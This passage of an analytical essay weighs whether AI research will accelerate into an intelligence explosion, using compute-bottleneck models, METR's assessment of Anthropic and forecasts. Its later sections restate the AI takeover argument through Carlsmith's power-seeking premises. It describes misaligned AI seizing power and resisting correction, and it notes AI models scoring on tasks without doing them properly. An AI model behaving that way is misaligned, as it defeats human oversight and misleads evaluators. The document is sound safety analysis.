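Forethought argues that figures from manufacturing greatly overstate the problem. Economists usually observe the effects of changing the ratio of workers to machines by a factor of about two, but a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also study the effects of adding workers rather than making them cleverer, whereas better AI researchers could design more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Software also differs from manufacturing in that doubling its efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments with models of the same capability, so the supply of experiments is not really fixed.

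A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that these do not become more plentiful because the largest runs keep growing. Forethought replies that, if this were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size than it used to, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that such experiments are not strictly necessary. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing, since total compute and the number of researchers both grew throughout the decade.

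Forethought also denies that research has to follow a single sequence of steps. There may be several routes to better AI, such as small experiments, cleverer tools around existing models or better training data, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Forethought still takes the objection seriously, and estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress will multiply effective training compute (the amount of compute adjusted for software efficiency) by at least 100,000 in under a year without more hardware.

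How much limited computing power would slow AI research depends heavily on whether small experiments reveal what works in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where past gains in training efficiency came from. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of language-modelling performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with various improvements removed and measured how much more compute they needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten, and adding published estimates for others brought the total to less than a hundred.

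Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared designs at different scales. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. By extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they accounted for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data made up 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is uncertain because the largest model in these tests had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than a leading system.

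A company that had to rely on small experiments could have found the transformer, which already did better in small tests, though it would have underestimated the benefit. The new rule for dividing compute would have been harder to find because it made little difference at small scale. Researchers had adopted the old rule partly because they tested it on models that were too small, and even a very clever analysis of those results alone might not have revealed the mistake.

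### Training compute, chips and money

If some algorithms help only at large scale, a company needs a lot of computing power to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising algorithmic quality to a million would then change nothing unless the company also got more compute.

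Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the same pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because companies kept scaling up. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for and find other kinds of improvement.

Lambert's point about waiting for training runs to finish also applies here. Eth and Davidson argue in their report for Forethought that better algorithms have made training runs more efficient and could continue to do so. A company could use part of each gain to shorten runs instead of training larger models. Training time would then slow an acceleration without necessarily stopping it.

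Chip production is harder to speed up with software. Better chip designs still have to be manufactured, and new factories and power plants take years to build. The world's AI computing capacity has recently been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but this growth requires enormous and rising investment. If the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to spend in 2026 doubled every year, it would exceed the present output of the world economy within eight years. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

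Defenders of a fast takeoff can respond that more capable AI brings in more revenue, which companies can spend on compute to build still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still pay for most of their spending. They show that this economic loop and the software loop can together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The economic loop does not require the whole economy to grow quickly, because a single company can buy more chips as its own sales rise.

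This reply works better for one company than for the industry. A company with a sudden lead could buy or rent existing chips within weeks by outbidding its rivals, but the industry as a whole would have to wait for more chips to be made. Scarce chips might therefore slow AI progress overall while helping the leader pull ahead, which is nearly the opposite of what Hanson expected from growth spread across an economy.

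### Data, judgement and physical experiments

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues cite his argument as evidence against acceleration. They distinguish data for the first stage of training, where filtering the text probably gives a one-time boost, from data for later stages, which is easier to produce in quantity. AI systems could help produce this later-stage data by designing exercises and marking the answers. This should work best where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics, and less well for tasks such as running a company or negotiating a treaty.

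Human judgement is a bottleneck as long as people do some essential part of the research better than AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth speeds up only when AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the human share of the work as shrinking as the technology improves. In the arithmetic at the start of this section, if that share falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up rises from 10-fold to 100-fold. The paper leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so it shows only how the human bottleneck might disappear.

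Physical experiments matter less for improving AI software than for almost any other research, because the software runs on machines that already exist. They matter more for making new kinds of chips, and most of all for what a superintelligence could do once it exists, such as developing a drug or a weapon. MIRI expects simulations to save much of the time these experiments take, but simulations help only where scientists already understand a process well enough to model it. Slow experiments could therefore delay a superintelligence's power over the physical world without much delaying its creation.

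### Spurts that fizzle

A bottleneck may have little effect at first but limit progress later. Cunningham and colleagues imagine that training an AI depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each accounts for 50 of the 100 units of compute that training takes. If AI makes the one it can improve twice as efficient, the total falls to 75 units. A tenfold improvement brings it down to 55, and a thousandfold improvement to just over 50, so the whole process never becomes twice as efficient.

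Progress might still accelerate at first, because each gain produces a better AI, which improves the second algorithm faster. The acceleration then fades as the first algorithm comes to take up nearly all the computing, and resumes only if AI learns to improve that one too. Acceleration can also end because an algorithm reaches its limit. If the programs that carry out calculations on a chip already use half its capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. AI software as a whole may have much more room to improve. Davidson and Houlden assume in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over the research, but this is a guess about a limit nobody has come near.

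A company early in a spurt would have trouble telling whether the spurt was about to end, because its measurements would look much the same either way. Thorstad's example of world population is a warning against extending such a curve, but it is no reason to assume that every curve will flatten before AI becomes dangerous. Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR, an organization that assesses risks from advanced AI, that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

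AI research might also accelerate while the wider economy hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. The feedback loop can continue even if only the narrow ones improve. For example, AI could keep getting better at optimizing code but remain unreliable at work where success is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one, though a narrow system might become broadly capable by discovering a much more efficient way of learning.

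This makes Christiano's test less reliable as a warning, because world output would not double in four years if the acceleration stayed inside AI research. However, a system with only narrow abilities might be unable to persuade, plan or manage well enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Whether it could depends on which abilities are hard to check, and some dangerous ones, such as breaking into computers, are easy to check.

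### Months or decades

The length of the delay depends on how strict the limit is and how far AI still has to go when it takes over the research. The table shows how long two hypothetical amounts of progress would take, with each amount measured in years of progress at the earlier pace. It uses the formula given earlier, with equal weight on thinking and compute, and assumes unlimited thinking.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up | Ten years of progress | Fifty years of progress |
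|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times | 5 years | 25 years |
| 0.71 | about 6 times | 1 year 9 months | about 9 years |
| 0.83 | about 32 times | 4 months | 1 year 7 months |
| 0.87 | about 100 times | 5 weeks | 6 months |

These times are too short if improvements get harder to find while compute stays fixed, and too long if AI learns to do more with each experiment or companies get more chips. Every elasticity in the table is below 1, which in this model keeps growth from becoming infinite, but several still allow a takeoff that most people would call fast. A sceptic of fast takeoff therefore has to show that the bottleneck in research is tight, not only that it exists.

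Waiting for ordinary experiments, training runs or managers' decisions seems likely to cause a delay of months. Companies can shorten all of these waits and would have strong reasons to. New chip factories and power supplies would take years. A delay of decades would require a larger obstacle, such as a need for much larger training runs just as the growth of compute slows. If superintelligence required a thousand times the compute of the largest existing run, and compute kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, companies would have enough in about six years. If growth fell to 20 percent a year because money or electricity ran short, it would take 38 years.

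The best-known forecasts of a long delay are about economic growth rather than the speed of AI progress itself. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. The results are preliminary, and to estimate past automation, they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when.

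Even if these dates are right, they apply to the whole economy, including work such as building houses and caring for the sick. An AI company doesn't have to automate that work to build a superintelligence, and an AI doesn't have to do it to cause serious harm. Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers sooner. An economy needs all of its essential parts to work, so an attacker with an AI that is superhuman only at software could do enormous damage by breaking one of them, such as the financial system.

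## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

By 2026, AI systems were doing so much of the work at leading AI companies that researchers could look for the feedback loop in current data, instead of inferring it from the history of chips, chess programs and factories. But a speed-up does not show that the loop is strong. If AI doubled the speed of research and later models added nothing further, progress would continue at the doubled speed without accelerating.

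### A condition with three terms

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute. Three numbers, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

Return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the same quantity as r in the earlier software estimates. Here it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort includes staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, so the return is 1.

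The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Across past models, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.72 (the mathematical constant e), or about 7 points for each tripling. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, the last term is 6.5.

That leaves the response of research to AI capability. Suppose a company triples the efficiency of its algorithms, so its next model scores about 7 points higher. With a return of 1, research effort also has to triple if the next tripling is to take no longer than the last. The better model must therefore triple research effort by itself, which works out at about 15 percent more for every point on the index. (This figure counts growth continuously. In ordinary compound terms it is closer to 17 percent.)

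To roughly estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues compare two versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, a 7-point improvement multiplies research effort by a little under 1.9 instead of the required 3, and progress would slow down without more people and chips. Meeting the condition over all 16 points would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

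The 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising. For example, if the first 10 of those points had made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the last 6 had raised that to 4 times, the average would still be 9 percent, but the response over the last 6 points would be about 16 percent, just above the threshold.

### How far the inputs could be wrong

The threshold depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5 times, for small models, to 10 times, for everything that goes into a model. They also note that OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding AIs had risen a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. The table shows the threshold under several assumptions, with the last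 term held at 6.5.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a year | 3 times a year | 2.1 | 7 percent |
| 3 times a year | 3 times a year | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 2.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 0.8 | 18 percent |
| 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 0.5 | 32 percent |

In the top row, a response of 9 percent would be enough. But the engineers probably overestimated their gain, and labour is only part of research effort. If the true gain over those 16 points was twofold, the response was about 4 percent, which would not be enough in any row.

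Of the three numbers, 6.5 is the best measured, but it depends on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute at every scale. Tests by Gundlach and colleagues contradict that assumption.

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on how much research speeds up as AI becomes more capable. In their note for METR, two of them call the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. Another way to estimate this response is to work out how many extra copies of an AI would be as useful as a better AI, then multiply by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Older data suggest that one index point is worth roughly 15 to 30 percent more copies. For a response of 15 percent per index point, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI if the upper estimate is right, and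 all of it if the lower one is. No company has published the share it spends.

### The companies' own figures

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines without regard to quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that it still implies each researcher's output more than doubled if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

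Surveys are also unreliable. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its best model than they would with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR criticized the sample size and wording of an earlier Anthropic survey, and pointed out that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Controlled trials can instead underestimate the benefit. METR thinks its own trial of software developers probably did, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI tended to be missing.

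Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Claude is now much better than people at this kind of AI research, but Anthropic set the goal, and a computer can score each attempt within moments. Lambert expects AI to do best under these conditions.

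Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude decide whether the model or the researcher proposed the better next step. The best model's proposal was judged better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This suggests that Claude's judgement is improving. It does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

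In a larger trial, Claude agents worked on the problem of training a strong AI model under a weaker one's supervision. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

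By August 2026, Claude was "leading" 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision (Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). The share had been under 1 percent in February, according to Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The share is also a poor measure of speed, since a project may still have to wait for the parts that people lead.

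OpenAI made a similar claim in September in *Research acceleration*. It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

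### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on how AI affects the pace of a whole company. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

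The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the estimate includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate without the newest models was 1.7. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

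METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Most of that share comes from AI that assists researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

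If 80 percent of the extra speed disappeared without AI, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as it used to, so AI would be making it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A company can therefore double its past pace before AI makes it twice as fast as it would be without AI. This helps explain an apparent contradiction with the risk report Anthropic published in August. Anthropic said there that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But METR thinks the public version of that report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

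The distinction matters because Anthropic has set a warning threshold at which it promises stronger precautions. It reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already reached it, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

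Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says publishing the details could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up research and says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

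The index may also exaggerate the improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls that October, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a company faster by the same amount. Time spent waiting for experiments could explain much of the difference between 12 and 2.

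A few months earlier, staff had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. Polls like these cannot show that research effort doubled between the two models, but if it had, the doubling would meet the 15 percent condition as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5.

### Evidence of a smaller effect

Progress across the industry looks steadier than progress inside Anthropic. Epoch AI's September 2026 update estimates that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the score rose at about 16 points a year. If AI had doubled the pace of research everywhere, the score should have started rising much faster. Epoch's finding and METR's estimate can both be right, because Epoch's index tracks the best released model from any company, while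 METR's estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. If Anthropic's acceleration continues, it should show up in Epoch's index once such models come out.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam looks for the effect in OpenAI's results on real research tasks and reads them as flat. His reading deserves some weight because these tasks are closer to the second term of the condition than general tests are, though one company's selection of tasks might miss improvements elsewhere.

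Whole research projects are harder still for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with an OpenAI model produced much the same outcome. Two projects are a small sample, and both models are older than the ones METR examined. Still, the failures fit Lambert's view that AI can run experiments well without being able to put together research that experts would accept.

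More code does not always mean more finished work. A September 2026 MIT Sloan article reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. An AI company differs from the average software developer because its product is the model, not the code. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that eight times as much code means close to eight times as much progress.

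### Time horizons past the end of the scale

For several years, the usual evidence of acceleration was METR's time horizon. METR finds out how long skilled people take on various tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Anthropic's summary gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The time horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to about four.

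METR has nearly run out of tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. It found that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that level unreliable. Models with true horizons of 30 and 300 hours could both score "at least 16", so the chart cannot show whether recent progress has sped up or slowed down.

The measurements were already uncertain before they reached that limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a range of 5 to 61 hours around the 12-hour estimate. It also reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged that the AI had scored without doing the task properly in at least 16 percent of its apparent successes. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

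A better set of tasks would extend the scale but would not show how much AI speeds up research. An AI that succeeds at 12-hour tasks only half the time saves little time if people must spend hours finding out which attempts failed. The same models succeeded four times out of five only on tasks of up to about an hour and a half.

### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

Even a perfect measurement of Anthropic's pace would not show whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute was still growing. Self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without that growth. Two companies could have the same record of doubling their pace in 2026 but differ afterward. At one, later models might be no more useful for research than the current ones, so the pace would level off. At the other, each new model might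 help more than the last, so the pace would keep rising.

A new method can also speed up AI progress, whether or not AI helped to invent it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

A self-sustaining loop can be just as hard to detect when it does exist. Burtsev's threshold, a ratio of 1 between feedback and growing difficulty, does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence. The effect also can grow only as each new model becomes ready for use. If the ratio is 1.2 and a new model takes six months, an initial gain can grow by at most 20 percent every six months, however fast the research goes, so it would take nearly two years to double. During that time the effect would be much smaller than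 the uncertainty in METR's estimate, and test scores would look like ordinary progress.

The lack of a visible explosion and a doubled pace of research are therefore both weak evidence about whether the loop is above the threshold. Better evidence would come from following several generations of models and measuring how much each one adds to research while compute and staff stay the same. Companies have most of the data needed for this but publish little of it.

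### Forecasts of automated research

Some forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would become useful in research. In 2025, Ege Erdil told Transformer (*When AI starts writing itself*) that AI models were very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering by themselves. Less than a year later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

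Forecasts vary widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions) gave an 8 percent chance. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance that an AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that the company's research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

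Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive even sooner, within a year, if the acceleration METR found compounds. She calls this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that each gain in capability will keep speeding up research enough to produce a larger gain. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures suggest that this was not yet happening, but their estimate uses earlier models than the ones METR examined.

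## The control argument restated without an intelligence explosion

Suppose the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic fades instead of compounding. AI would keep improving, perhaps for decades, but without an intelligence explosion, and one common account of the danger would no longer apply. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), for example, traces the warning of human extinction to a 1983 essay by Vinge and gives runaway self-improvement as the mechanism. If the warning had no other support, refuting the explosion would also refute the warning. We can check this by removing the explosion from the six-step argument and seeing which steps still hold.

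### The six premises without the explosion

To test whether the control argument depends on a fast takeoff, we can remove its second premise, that growth is fast. We still assume that superintelligence arrives eventually, say after thirty years of steady improvement, since otherwise there would be nothing to control.

| Premise | Without the explosion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over the work of improving AI | Untouched | This can happen even if each gain is smaller than the last |
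| Growth is fast | Deleted | |
| One project gains a decisive strategic advantage | Lost as stated | Fast growth was the reason for expecting it |
| A superintelligence could have almost any aim | Untouched | It concerns which aims and abilities can go together |
| Most aims make power useful | Untouched, but a weaker reason to expect a seizure of power | Power is still useful, but harder to seize |
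| Nobody can correct the mistake | Weakened | The AI still has a motive to resist, but may lack the means |

Speed doesn't appear in the premises about goals because they concern what a system aims at and what would help it succeed. An AI that tries to prove theorems benefits from money and computers whether it took three weeks or thirty years to develop. Critics can challenge these premises on other grounds. Bales and colleagues report that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined the supposedly universal subgoals and found that only some plausibly help with most goals. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, objects that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, which their training and their makers' intentions will constrain. If he is right, both fast and slow takeoffs would be less dangerous.

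Speed does affect how an AI is likely to pursue its goals. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that power can be useful for a goal without being worth the effort of seizing it. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would presumably help, but taking it over is "super duper duper expensive and hard". An AI that had surpassed everyone else in a month might find it easy. An AI that developed slowly among rivals and watchful owners might do better by obeying the law, at least until it was strong enough to gain more by seizing power.

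Dominance depends much more directly on speed, since a one-month lead means little in a takeoff that lasts decades. A slow takeoff therefore weakens the claim that nobody can correct the mistake. An AI's goals still give it a motive to resist correction, but in the original argument its ability to resist came from its dominance.

Bales and colleagues treat the danger of power-seeking AI separately from the singularity hypothesis, the claim that human-level AI will lead to rapid further progress and systems far more capable than people. They see the hypothesis as only one reason to expect AI systems that can gain power. They also argue that capable AIs could become very numerous because software is easy to copy, and that people may hand power to AI systems because the systems do useful work. The restated argument says that AI systems become very capable at whatever speed, that some have harmful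 aims, that these aims give them reason to gather power, and that they end up with too much of it for people to correct them. This last step must now provide most of the support that the intelligence explosion used to give the argument.

### Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking

The fullest argument of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain by having power over people.

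Carlsmith asked how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) by 2070. He divided the question into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
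| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very harmful ways (for example, causing over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

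Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

These probabilities can be multiplied because each is conditional on the earlier premises being true. But they are Carlsmith's judgements, and modest changes to all of them would change the result substantially. It would be about 13 percent if every estimate were ten percentage points higher, with the last one capped at 100 percent, and under 2 percent if every estimate were ten points lower.

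None of the six premises includes a claim about how fast AI improves. Speed matters most to the fifth, about whether the problem grows into a permanent loss of power. It could also change the estimate for the third, because a slow takeoff gives developers more practice on weaker systems. Suppose somebody put the fifth at 80 percent after a fast takeoff and 10 percent after a slow one, and kept Carlsmith's other numbers. The total risk would be about 10 percent with a fast takeoff and 1.3 percent with a slow one. For someone with these views, ruling out an explosion would remove most of the risk, but the remainder would still be far too large to ignore.

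### Thorstad's three hurdles

Thorstad commends Carlsmith and others for trying to do without the singularity hypothesis, but thinks their arguments face three hurdles that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's did not. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete with it and people have time to react. If it lacks the "cognitive superpowers" Bostrom describes, they have to show that it could cause an existential catastrophe and not just serious harm. And if the danger is further away, there is less reason to work on it today.

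Carlsmith's argument avoids part of the first hurdle. Thorstad asks how AI systems could form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, whereas Carlsmith's fifth premise says only that humanity loses power. Many AI systems could bring that about without any one of them ruling the rest. The point about time to react applies to Carlsmith's argument, but his numbers allow for it. He gives the fifth premise a probability of 40 percent, which implies that people would more likely than not prevent a permanent loss of power, even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. Thorstad complains that Carlsmith does not argue for this number at length.

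The second hurdle is harder to clear. Carlsmith replaces superpowers with more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money, coordinating, influencing people and getting access to weapons. Thorstad says that much more detailed argument is needed to show how these could lead to existential catastrophe. He points out that even setting off every existing nuclear weapon in order to kill everyone would probably fall far short of causing one. Examples of AI systems that crash markets, manipulate voters or misfire weapons are therefore not enough.

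The nuclear comparison shows how hard it is to destroy humanity, but is less informative about how hard it is to take power from people. After a nuclear war, the bombs would be gone and the survivors could rebuild. An AI system trying to keep its power would still be there, and would have reason to interfere with the rebuilding. It also would not have to kill most people to take power, just as past conquerors did not. Still, Thorstad is right that a trillion-dollar disaster is far short of permanent control, and a list of abilities doesn't explain how an AI would get from one to the other.

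The argument for waiting has weakened the most over time. Thorstad suggests that safety methods designed for today's AI may be useless for later systems, just as methods designed for earlier logic-based expert systems might be useless for deep learning. Future generations would also be richer and better informed, and might have fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty. These are good reasons to wait if the danger is fifty years away. But a slow takeoff lasting twenty years could begin next year, and the systems at its start would probably use methods much like today's.

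OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher and Clark's forecast of an AI that builds its own successor are both for 2028. Company targets and executives' forecasts are weak evidence, and Thorstad could fairly say that AI researchers have been too optimistic before. Even so, it is much harder now than in 2021 to be confident that the relevant systems are decades away. Someone who is now certain that these systems will be possible by 2070 would replace Carlsmith's first estimate with 100 percent, which raises his original result from about 5 percent to about 8 percent.

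### Weak and strong singularity hypotheses

Carlsmith leaves the speed of AI progress open. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson instead defend a more modest claim about speed. They distinguish a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying for AI safety but has much better arguments for it.

Thorstad argues against a strong version of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, in which the general intelligence of self-improving AI grows at an accelerating rate until AI systems are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and firmly in control of humanity's future. He quotes two descriptions of how intelligent these systems would have to become. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set a minimum of 100 to 1,000 times the human level, and Chalmers describes a machine at least as far above the most intelligent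 human as that human is above a mouse.

A weak version holds, roughly, that once AI systems can contribute to AI research, there will be a period of rapid progress in which their abilities change enough to matter for safety. This doesn't require sustained acceleration or such an enormous gap at the end. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar conclusion. It calls the most extreme takeoffs "highly improbable" but considers safety-relevant changes within a short time credible.

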